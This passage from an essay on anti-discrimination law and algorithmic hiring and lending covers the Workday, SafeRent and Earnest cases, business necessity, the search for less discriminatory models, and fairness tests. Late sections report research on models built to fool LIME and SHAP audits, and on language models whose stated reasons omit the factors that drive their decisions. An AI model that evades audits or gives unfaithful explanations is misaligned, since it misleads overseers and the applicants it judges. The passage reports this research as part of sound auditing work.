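To show intent, Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects. Lin followed appeals court precedent that, in line with *Feeney*, awareness of an effect is not enough. She refused to let him redraft the intentional discrimination claim, but said he could ask to restore it if Workday's documents showed discriminatory intent. No later ruling has restored it, and in June 2026 his federal claims were still the three for disparate impact.

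In May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim against Workday to go forward as a *collective action*, which people join by opting in (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. One of the tools rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as strong, good, fair or low.

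Workday objected that customers choose which features to use, and that many applicants were not qualified for the jobs. Lin answered that the collective includes only people whose applications went through the AI. She said that whether the AI disadvantages older people is a question common to all of them, and quoted Scalia's remark in *Dukes* about biased tests. Qualifications might affect what an individual could recover, but they are not part of the prima facie case for disparate impact.

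Kim and Eisler rely on this ruling because Lin called Workday's system a "unified policy", which the women in *Dukes* lacked. But she found only that Mobley had substantially alleged such a policy, under a standard not much stricter than the one in 2024, and she left Workday free to show later that its AI does not work in a unified way. The only immediate effect was that people could be notified of the case. Workday had warned that this could mean notifying hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period.

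The collective grew in July 2025, when Lin included applicants screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. In November, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination and violations of California law. Lin found some of the claims inadequate in an order of 6 March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thought the order had changed little.

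A May 2026 ruling on which documents Workday must hand over may matter more to the outcome. Mobley's lawyers wanted Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data, which an expert could use to calculate selection rates. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. The bias tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to the customers, and Workday had no right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

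Kim and Eisler describe this shortage of information, and here it persisted three years into a lawsuit with a known defendant and a known product. Meanwhile, Workday can tell the public that it tests for bias. In a statement quoted by Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, the company said "We rigorously test our products" and that its technology considers only job qualifications.

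On 22 June 2026 Lin let the California claims proceed. Workday had argued that state law could not cover people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she found it enough that Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that an agent is directly liable under state law for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. If that reasoning is upheld, applicants across the country can use California's effects rule against a California vendor, whatever happens to the federal rule.

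HR Dive reports that Lin also allowed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer, who alleges that the software treats signs such as medical leave as proxies for ill health. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday is liable as an employer in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

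According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the judge had refused by early July to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims based on age. Two appeals courts in other circuits have said applicants cannot, so the age claim could fail on that point after years of litigation.

The plaintiffs have now asked to represent nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability, so the full *Dukes* test now applies. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday also says there is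 no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. In effect, it argues that its 11,500 customers resemble Wal-Mart's store managers. The hearing is scheduled for 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

The plaintiffs' best reply is that a common model underlies the settings and that its effect can be measured across customers. To prove this, they will need data showing which applicants the AI scored, how it scored them and what the employers then did.

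### Louis v. SafeRent

Tenants have brought similar claims against the companies that score them. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of the rent directly to the landlord. She had a long record of paying rent on time, but the building's managers turned her down because of a score from SafeRent Solutions and told her they could not override it.

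In a suit filed in 2022, Louis and others alleged that the score gave weight to credit history and to debts unrelated to rent, but none to the voucher. Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to hold vouchers and have lower credit scores on average, so landlords using the score would reject more of them. The challenged practice was the scoring formula, and the pool was voucher holders who applied to landlords using it. To show the gap, the plaintiffs had to begin with general statistics about credit because SafeRent held the actual scores.

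In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the Fair Housing Act claims against SafeRent proceed, although the company argued that landlords made the decisions. The Act's ban on making housing unavailable is not limited to landlords, and SafeRent had allegedly designed the formula that produced the rejections. The same month, a federal judge in Connecticut ruled after a trial that another screening company, CoreLogic, was not liable under the Act for a tool that flagged criminal records. In that case, the landlord had chosen which records to flag and what to do about them. Lin made a similar distinction in *Mobley* between software that screens applicants and a spreadsheet.

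SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years the company may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts have validated it. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. Because there was no trial, the plaintiffs never had to prove how far apart the groups' scores were.

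## How a disparity is justified and when an alternative defeats the justification

A disparity is not unlawful by itself. The three-year employment rule in the screener example produces an impact ratio of 0.70, which is enough for a prima facie case under Title VII, but the employer can defend the rule by proving business necessity. If it does, the claimant must show that there is a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Few cases about software have reached this stage, so most of the law comes from disputes over paper tests.

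### Albemarle and the validation of tests

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court explained what an employer has to prove. Albemarle required applicants for skilled lines of work at its paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, to pass two tests of general ability, one of which was the Wonderlic test that Duke Power had used. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job related. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which the mill's own officials carried out. Supervisors ranked the workers in ten groups of jobs, and the psychologist checked whether workers with higher rankings also had higher test scores.

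The trial judge accepted the study, but the Supreme Court found four faults in it:

- Scores matched the rankings in some groups of jobs and not in others.
- The supervisors had such vague instructions that nobody could tell what they were judging.
- Most of the jobs were near the top of each line, although the company used the tests to fill jobs at the bottom.
- The workers in the study were experienced and white, while many of the people taking the tests were young, inexperienced and not white.

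A developer can make any of these mistakes with a predictive model, for instance by training it on data about senior staff and using it to choose trainees.

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the guidelines on employee selection that the EEOC now proposes to rescind. They recognise three ways to *validate* a test, which means to show that it is job related:

| Method | What the employer shows | Example |
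|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The test is a fair sample of the work | A typing test for a typist |
| Criterion validity | Scores predict a measure of job performance | Salespeople with higher scores later sell more |
| Construct validity | The test measures a trait, and the job requires that trait | A test of spatial ability for crane operators, with evidence that the job needs it |

The three-year rule has no content validity, because having been employed is not a sample of any work. For construct validity, the employer would have to show that unbroken employment measures something like reliability. That would be difficult, since people also stop working because they are ill, have children or lose their jobs when a factory closes. The employer would have the best chance of establishing criterion validity, by showing that people with gaps in their work history do the job less well.

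Vendors of predictive models usually rely on criterion validity too, because they have fitted their scores to some recorded outcome. The guidelines generally accept a correlation that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. With records on 100 workers, a correlation must be about 0.2 to meet that standard, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 10,000 workers, 0.02 is enough, although a score that weak accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The agencies foresaw this problem and said they would closely review any procedure that combines a low correlation, a large sample and a large disparity.

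Kim and Eisler argue that a company that cannot explain its model will struggle to defend it as job related. That is true for content and construct validity, which depend on knowing what the model measures. To show criterion validity, however, an employer needs only the model's scores and the outcomes, so it may still be able to justify a model that nobody can explain.

The employer may also have to defend its cut-off. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far more women than men failed to do. A federal appeals court held that the cut-off had to reflect the minimum needed to do the job successfully. The authority later satisfied the court that its cut-off met this standard. Other courts and the Office of Legal Counsel have interpreted business necessity more loosely. Under the *Lanning*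 approach, the hypothetical lender that refuses everyone above a 10% risk of default would have to justify the 10% cut-off as well as the score.

### Whether predictive accuracy is enough

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst worried that business necessity would excuse almost any competently built model. If a model's target is job related, any model that predicts it looks job related too. The employer could then win even if the correlations came from past prejudice or faulty records.

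In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim argued that correlation alone cannot justify a disparity, because a model is made of correlations and would always pass a test based on correlation alone. She would require the employer to show that the model is substantively meaningful as well as statistically valid. The employer would have to defend its choice of what the model predicts and show that problems in the data had not biased the results.

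Suppose a company trains a model to predict which recruits will stay for two years. Women have been leaving early because of a hostile manager, and the model correctly predicts that similar women will too. Barocas and Selbst feared that courts would require such a company to show only that its prediction is accurate. On Kim's view, the company would also have to explain why the women left.

*Albemarle* gives Kim's argument considerable support. The company's study found statistically significant correlations, but the company lost partly because the supervisors' rankings were an unreliable measure of performance. A year later, however, the Court in *Washington v. Davis* accepted a police test that predicted results in the training course, without proof that those results predicted performance as an officer. Kim's argument is strongest when the target is someone's opinion, such as a supervisor's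 rating, and harder to make when the target is an event such as loan default, although default can also depend on the interest rate the lender chose.

### When groups have different base rates

A company may defend its model by saying that it is equally accurate for every group. There are several ways to measure that, and they conflict when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning that the outcome is more common in one group than in another. In the lending example, the base rate of default was 7% for white applicants and 13% for Black applicants:

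| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 20% | 80% |
| Share of refused applicants who would default | 15% | 15% |
| Share of applicants who would repay but are refused | 18% | 78% |
| Share of applicants who would default but are approved | 57% | 8% |

The lender can correctly say that a refusal means the same thing for both groups, because 15% of the people it refuses in each group would default. A Black applicant who would have repaid can answer, also correctly, that people like her are four times as likely to be refused as white applicants who would have repaid.

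Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable. Chouldechova's version follows from one equation:

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

Here *f* is the share of good borrowers the lender refuses, *p* is the base rate of default, *v* is the share of refused applicants who would default, and *t* is the share of defaulters the lender refuses. If *v* and *t* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a model that never refuses a good borrower.

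The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be misclassified as higher risk. Critics replied that the comparison ignored the groups' different base rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that those base rates come from arrests, and that no reliable data exists on who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily, a change that makes the program worse at predicting arrests may not make it worse at predicting crime.

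That objection is weaker in lending, because a lender records missed payments directly. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai show that many business necessity defences are incomplete. A company that says a fairer model would be less accurate also has to say what the model would predict less accurately, and why the business needs to predict it.

No federal statute requires equal error rates, so a model does not break the law merely by failing one of these measures. The mathematics also does not show that a disparity is necessary. The lender in the example knows only where people live. If it also looked at each applicant's record of paying rent, it might find many southern applicants who are likely to repay. A model that used those records could be more accurate and refuse fewer Black applicants, even if the groups' base rates stayed the same.

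### What "equally effective" means

In *Albemarle*, the Court allowed a claimant to defeat a validated test by showing that another test without a similar racial effect would "also serve" the employer's legitimate interest. It treated such a showing as evidence that the employer was using the test as a pretext for discrimination. In *Watson* (1988), four justices wrote that the cost and burden of an alternative help determine whether it would be equally effective. Both decisions came before *Wards Cove*, so they are part of the law that Congress in 1991 told courts to apply. Neither decision settles how much extra cost or lost accuracy an employer has to accept.

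Regulators have not settled how much more an alternative may cost, either. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that HUD changed its position. In 2020 the department said that a defendant need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that an alternative would not fail just because it cost somewhat more.

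Under Title VII, a claimant must also show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative. A federal appeals court held in *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006) that this requires showing the employer had an opportunity to adopt it. A claimant who first describes a better model in an expert's report, years after the employer rejected her, may therefore lose. Proposing an alternative to the employer early and in writing is safer.

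### Many models with the same accuracy

With paper tests, claimants often struggled to find an alternative. Predictive models may make this easier because many different models can be equally accurate at the same task, which is called *model multiplicity*. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that is right about nine people out of ten. Ten different models could each be that accurate on the same ten people, with each model wrong about a different person.

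Equally accurate models can also make different errors for different groups. Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 50 of each would repay. One model's only errors are approving 20 men who would default and refusing 20 women who would repay, so it approves 70 men and 30 women. Another makes 10 errors of each type in each group, so it approves 50 men and 50 women. Both models make 40 errors in 200 decisions, so both are 80% accurate.

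Black and colleagues conclude that a model with a disparate impact almost always has a less discriminatory alternative that performs equally well. They count two models as performing equally well if any difference in performance has no practical effect on the organisation using them. Developers are unlikely to come across the less discriminatory model by accident, because each choice of data, features and settings rules out other models that they never test.

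Researchers and a lender's monitor have found such models in practice. Amanda Coston and colleagues, working with a criminal risk tool, found models whose accuracy was within 1% of the original's and whose racial disparity in selection rates was more than 10% smaller. The online lender Upstart let an independent monitor examine its model after civil rights groups raised concerns. The monitor found several alternatives that reduced the disparity for Black borrowers and performed comparably. But the monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement on whether Upstart should adopt one, because the two sides disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

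In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that courts should require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before they use one. A company would have to prove, as part of its business necessity defence, that it had made this search. They say it makes little sense to call a model necessary if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate one with less disparate effect. The company would test candidate models for disparities, try changes at several stages of development and record why it stopped searching. How much effort is reasonable would depend on the cost, industry practice and the size of the disparity.

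The practical case for a duty to look for alternatives is strong because a company already compares many models while looking for the most accurate one, and a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the computers to do so. The duty has weaker legal support. Some appeals courts in the early 1970s required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, but *Albemarle* and then section 703(k) required the claimant to show that one did. The best support for the duty is the instruction in the 1978 guidelines that employers investigate suitable alternatives as part of a validation study, and that support will be lost if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines. Developers also need data on race to compare candidate models, and whether they may choose between models on that basis is a separate legal question.

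### How far a search can succeed

Chien and colleagues reviewed 15 enforcement actions over algorithms. They list finding an equally accurate and less discriminatory model among the main problems that researchers could help solve. Part of the difficulty is that an alternative can perform well on existing data but fail in use. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that a claimant can almost always produce a rule that outperforms the company's model on existing data. Suppose a lender has one file of past borrowers and another of recent applicants. A rule could approve exactly those past borrowers who repaid and every recent applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the first file and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for choosing the next borrower.

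Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should ask how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new people. If a company uses a simple formula because it has little data, a claimant's much more complicated model may only have memorised that data. Two models of the same type are easier to compare.

Two models may look identical during development, so a company picks one at random. A year later, data on real applicants shows that the other would have had a smaller disparity. The company then has a good reason to switch, but the later data is a poor basis for saying that its original choice was wrong.

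A company might argue that no fairer model can exist because the groups have different base rates. Laufer and colleagues calculate when that is true. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good candidates it selects minus the share of bad candidates it selects, with the second share weighted by how serious it is to select a bad candidate. Suppose there are two groups of 500 people, 60% of the first and 40% of the second would do the job well, and the two kinds of mistake are equally serious. A perfect model selects 300 people from the first group and 200 from the second, and scores 1. To equalise the selection rates, it could reject 100 good candidates from the first group. It would then select 400 of the 500 good candidates and no bad ones, and score 0.8.

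A company whose model scores 0.8 or less therefore cannot claim that base rates make the disparity unavoidable. Scoring above 0.8 would require selecting roughly 92% of the good candidates and only 8% of the bad ones, and few hiring models come close. But the calculation assumes that someone already knows who would do well, so it shows that a better selection is possible without showing that anyone could build a model to make it.

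Experimental results are more modest. Laufer and colleagues retrained standard models on random samples of the data and chose the one with the smallest disparity out of 100. On a dataset of adults' incomes, the gap in selection rates fell by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model, 1.7 for another and about 1 for a third. The third type also became slightly more useful, but the second became less useful. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant improvement.

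The model that looked fairest during the search was often not the fairest on new data, so Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for having tested and rejected a model that later turns out to be better. Such a penalty would also discourage companies from searching.

Lenders have argued against requiring a search for less discriminatory models because it could in principle go on forever. Hays and colleagues propose that the company set a cost for training another model and a dollar value for reducing the disparity, then stop when the expected benefit of another model is below its cost. If training costs $500 and the company values each percentage point of reduced disparity at $50,000, it stops when it expects the next model to reduce the disparity by less than 0.01 percentage points. The method gives a statistical upper limit on that expected reduction, which the company could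 show to a court.

On several credit and housing datasets, the gains from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in some cases became extremely small after fewer than ten. These searches were short enough to undermine the complaint that searches never end. But the company decides how much reducing disparity is worth, and a company that sets that value near zero can stop searching almost at once, so a court would have to examine the value it chose.

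The rule also covers only the kind of search the company chose to run. Retraining the screener's scoring stage a thousand times would not change the outcome for the 232 Black applicants whom the three-year rule had already rejected.

### Proving that a work sample would do as well

Suppose a claimant proposes that the employer drop the three-year rule and give every applicant a *work sample* instead, a short exercise taken from the job. An expert estimates the result:

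| | White selected | Black selected | Total | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year rule | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 384 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 104 of 400 (26%) | 384 | 0.93 |

The employer fills the same number of places, and the remaining gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The claimant has shown that the work sample is less discriminatory, but she still has to show that the people it selects would do the job just as well.

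The employer can't answer that directly from its records, because it has performance ratings only for people it hired, and everyone it hired under the rule had three years of continuous employment. Nobody knows how the people it rejected would have performed. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and Laufer and colleagues note that it also affects lenders, who see repayment only from people who got loans.

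The claimant can supply the missing evidence in several ways. A work sample that covers the main tasks of the job can have content validity, which can be shown without performance records. Her expert could also give the work sample to current employees and check whether those who do well on it also do well at work, though *Albemarle* is a warning against relying only on experienced staff. The best evidence would come from people who joined before the employer adopted the rule, like the white workers without diplomas in *Griggs*.

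A trial would be better still, but even a large one leaves some doubt. Suppose the employer uses the rule one year and the work sample the next, and hires 384 people each year. If 80% of each year's hires perform well, the margin of error on the difference is still nearly six percentage points. No claimant could prove exactly equal performance, so "equally effective" has to allow some tolerance.

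The claimant should also address cost. Software applies the three-year rule for almost nothing, while the employer would have to set and mark 1,400 work samples, which would cost $28,000 at $20 each. A large company choosing 384 people would find it hard to call that a serious burden, but a small firm with the same number of applicants might not.

### How lenders search for alternatives

Lenders have more experience with these searches than employers do, because federal examiners used to ask about them. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. All the lenders covered by fair lending law had teams responsible for testing models, but their methods varied widely.

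Most interviewees described *drop-one analysis*, in which the lender removes one feature, retrains the model, checks the disparity and repeats this with the next feature. This works poorly when several features, such as an applicant's district and choice of bank, carry the same information. One engineer called drop-one an "old school method" that no longer works. A few firms instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

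Other firms accepted no loss of performance. A former regulator described several companies as "0 change". A vendor recalled modellers who insisted that a difference of 0.000001 in a common measure of accuracy was meaningful. That is hard to defend statistically, because if a model classifies 90% of 10,000 test cases correctly, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points, thousands of times larger than that difference. Another vendor asked why a lender would let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse any loss to reduce a disparity.

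The fair lending team could usually only give advice, and business executives could reject an alternative and accept the legal risk. One lawyer did not think lenders were expected to make unprofitable decisions.

Some lenders never considered alternatives. A lawyer at one institution said the institution compares a model's predictions with each group's historical default rate, and treats the model as low risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. The lender that scores people by district would pass that check, because its predictions of 7% and 13% match its records. The check may help establish business necessity, but it does not show whether another model would refuse fewer Black applicants.

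Black and colleagues interviewed no one from smaller institutions or state regulators, so the range of practice may be wider than they found. Interviewees said that examinations did more than the threat of lawsuits to make lenders search for alternatives. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so if that lawyer's account is typical, many lenders will now search less.

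### The Earnest settlement

States can apply some of the pressure that federal examiners no longer apply. Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The terms are in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations.

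Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the *cohort default rate*, the average rate at which borrowers from a college default. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. Like the district in the lending example, the rate reflects other people's records, so a graduate who had never missed a payment could get a worse score because others from the same college had defaulted.

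Earnest would have had trouble proving business necessity if the allegations were true. The state alleged that Earnest's staff picked the model's features and weights on the theory that they would predict default, but had no firm procedure for checking whether they did. It also alleged that the company then designed another model at least partly to copy the earlier decisions, and never tested its models for disparate impact. These are much the same failings as Duke Power's, so we can learn little from the case about what would happen to a lender with a carefully validated model.

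Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and a ranking of colleges, and to test its models every year. It must also keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction, and each loan's repayment history. An expert would need these records to compare the model with an alternative, though they cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid.

The settlement requires Earnest to retrain or modify its models where necessary to comply with lending and discrimination laws. It does not expressly require a search for less discriminatory models, so any duty to search depends on what those laws require. The state relied partly on the federal credit statute, and that part of its case would be harder to make after Regulation B changed in July 2026. But it also alleged that using the cohort default rate was an unfair practice under Massachusetts consumer law, which the federal change does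 not alter.

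## What fairness tests detect and what they miss

Earnest has to test its models every year, but "test" can refer to several procedures. Some check whether a model relies on a protected trait, which bears on disparate treatment. Others compare outcomes across groups, which bears on disparate impact. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other on the same applicants.

A common notation makes the tests easier to compare. Let *a* and *b* be two values of a protected trait, such as two races, and let *x* be everything else in an applicant's file. The decision *f*(*x*, *a*) is 1 if the system selects the applicant and 0 if it rejects them. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would do the job well or repay the loan, and 0 if not.

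| Test | Condition for passing | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the trait | The decision depends on *x* alone | Did the company openly sort people by the trait? |
| Attribute-swap test | *f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *b*) for every file *x* | Would changing the trait have changed the decision? |
| Causal fairness | The decision stays the same after a change in the trait and in everything the trait would have altered | Treatment or impact, depending on the assumptions |
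| Feature attribution | The trait contributes nothing to any score | Which features, including possible proxies, drove the decision? |
| Stated reasons | The explanation does not rely on the trait | Is there direct evidence of reliance on the trait? |
| Selection rates | The share with *f* = 1 is the same in both groups | Is there a prima facie case of disparate impact? |
| Error rates | Among people with the same *y*, the share with *f* = 1 is the same in both groups | Does the company's justification hold for each group? |

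Tests for use of the trait show whether a decision depends on the trait. That dependence stands in for intent, which in law usually concerns why a person acted. It is a good substitute when someone wrote the trait into the rule, as in *Manhart*. But the tests miss intent when a lender bases decisions on a borrower's district because of the district's racial make-up, since changing the borrower's recorded race would change nothing. They can also suggest intent where there was none, as when a language model's output depends on names and nobody at the company knows.

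### Removing the trait

The simplest check is to read the list of inputs and confirm that the trait is not on it. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness". If the trait is on the list, an analyst can retrain the model without it and count how many decisions change.

A fairness test that finds nothing proves little if the application still contains proxies for race or gender. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. A simple model could still predict the applicants' race and gender quite accurately. Proxies can include experience in a job held mostly by one sex, or a recognisable dialect in writing or speech. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* also describes the wording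 of a résumé as a rich source of clues to gender.

A model's ability to infer race does not prove that it uses race. To find out whether it does, an analyst has to change the model or its inputs and see whether its decisions change.

### Swapping the trait

In an attribute-swap test, the analyst copies an application, changes only the protected trait or a name that signals it, and runs both versions. Economists tested human decisions this way long before anyone tested software. For a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

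Only the pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap. Call the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant passes *b*₁, and the number in which only the Black-named applicant passes *b*₂. With *n* pairs in all, the net gap is (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*n* and the share of decisions that flip is (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/*n*. McNemar's test checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain:

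χ² = (|*b*₁ − *b*₂| − 1)² / (*b*₁ + *b*₂)

A χ² value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the test to 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for each. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white-named applicant passed in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The two applicants therefore got different decisions in 5.8% of pairs, the pass rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for white-named applicants, and χ² was about 186.

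The result depends a good deal on how the tester sets up the swap. A name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". Testers therefore need many names for each group.

If the model compares candidates side by side, their order matters too. *Fragile preferences* found that, in comparisons between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. A tester who always listed the woman first would mostly have measured the effect of position.

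Testing a version of the résumé with no name can reveal effects that a comparison of named résumés alone would miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored named résumés lower than nameless ones, while others scored them higher. One version of Claude gave a strong finance résumé a higher score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name.

### Causal fairness

An attribute-swap test changes only the protected attribute in an applicant's file. But if a Black applicant had been white, she might have grown up in another district, gone to another school and worked for other employers. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva, proposes a test that accounts for such differences. The analyst draws a causal diagram and uses the applicant's record to estimate the background factors that race did not affect. The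 analyst then changes race in the diagram, recalculates every feature that race affects, and runs the model again. The model passes if each applicant's probability of selection stays the same.

Whoever draws the diagram has to assume facts that no dataset contains. In the hypothetical city from the lending example, 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants live in the north, where the lender approves everyone. No dataset shows how likely a Black applicant from the south would have been to live in the north if she had been white.

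One analyst might assume that people of each race have a fixed ranking in their access to the north, with the top 80% of white people and the top 20% of Black people living there. The applicant is in the bottom 80% of her ranking. If she were white with the same rank, she would live in the north in 60 of those 80 cases, or 75%. Another analyst might assume that her district as a white person would be drawn at random, regardless of where she lives now, which gives 80%. Both assumptions fit the lending records perfectly. The lender fails the test under either, but in a closer case the result could depend on which assumption the analyst chose, and nobody can check that choice.

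Some versions of the test let the analyst mark certain causal paths as acceptable. Suppose a screener applies the three-year employment rule, and discrimination by earlier employers left Black applicants with more gaps in their work histories. The screener passes only if the analyst treats continuous employment as a legitimate qualification. This is the same question as in the dispute over business necessity, and the causal diagram doesn't resolve it.

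*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how far a trait's proxies move each person's score. On a standard dataset of adults' incomes, the proxies raised men's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered women's by 8.0, in line with a gap of 17 percentage points in favourable decisions. Despite the title, neither of the paper's two datasets concerns hiring. The more proxies an analyst changes along with the trait, the closer this kind of test comes to measuring disparate impact.

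### Feature attribution

Attribution methods divide one applicant's score among the features that produced it. SHAP, the best known, starts from the average score, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each moves the score. Because the order affects these amounts, SHAP averages them over every possible order.

Suppose the average score is 50 and an applicant scores 30. Her expected score is 40 based only on the gap in her work history, and 46 based only on her college. The gap lowers the score by 10 points if it is counted first and by 16 if it is counted second, an average of 13. The college lowers it by 4 points if counted first and by 10 if counted second, an average of 7. Together they account for the full 20-point difference.

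If the college is a women's college, those seven points are a good reason to investigate, as Amazon's abandoned screener illustrates. But someone still has to judge whether the college is a proxy for sex, because the measured contribution of sex is always zero in a model that has no input for it.

A company could also manipulate the result. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how to build a model that relies on race for real people but not for the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. A claimant therefore has reason to ask for access to the model, not only the vendor's attributions.

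### Reading a model's stated reasons

Language models can explain their decisions. An explanation that relies on an applicant's race would be valuable evidence, but the absence of such an explanation proves much less.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal condition for when a factor affects a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. Adding or removing the factor must change decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, by McNemar's test, and the model must cite the factor in no more than 30% of the input pairs whose decisions differ. A remark that the factor should not matter counts as citing it.

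The study tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the file mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one explanation and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

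In hiring, the effects of race and gender that did not appear in the models' stated reasons ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, all in favour of Black or female candidates. In many other combinations of model and trait, the trait did appear, so the stated reasons are worth reading, but they cannot show that a system does not discriminate.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same problem with résumés without names. The résumés instead listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models' decisions differed by college, while their explanations sounded neutral. Prestige could explain some of this gap, but it shrank significantly when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the models' internal signals for race,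 which they had located using separate data.

### Comparing selection rates and error rates

Tests for effects compare groups of real applicants without changing their files, and they require only the decisions and each person's group. Strictly equal selection rates, which computer scientists call *demographic parity*, are more than the law requires. Chien and colleagues note that fairness research often equates disparate impact with unequal outcomes, which leaves out the justification and the search for alternatives.

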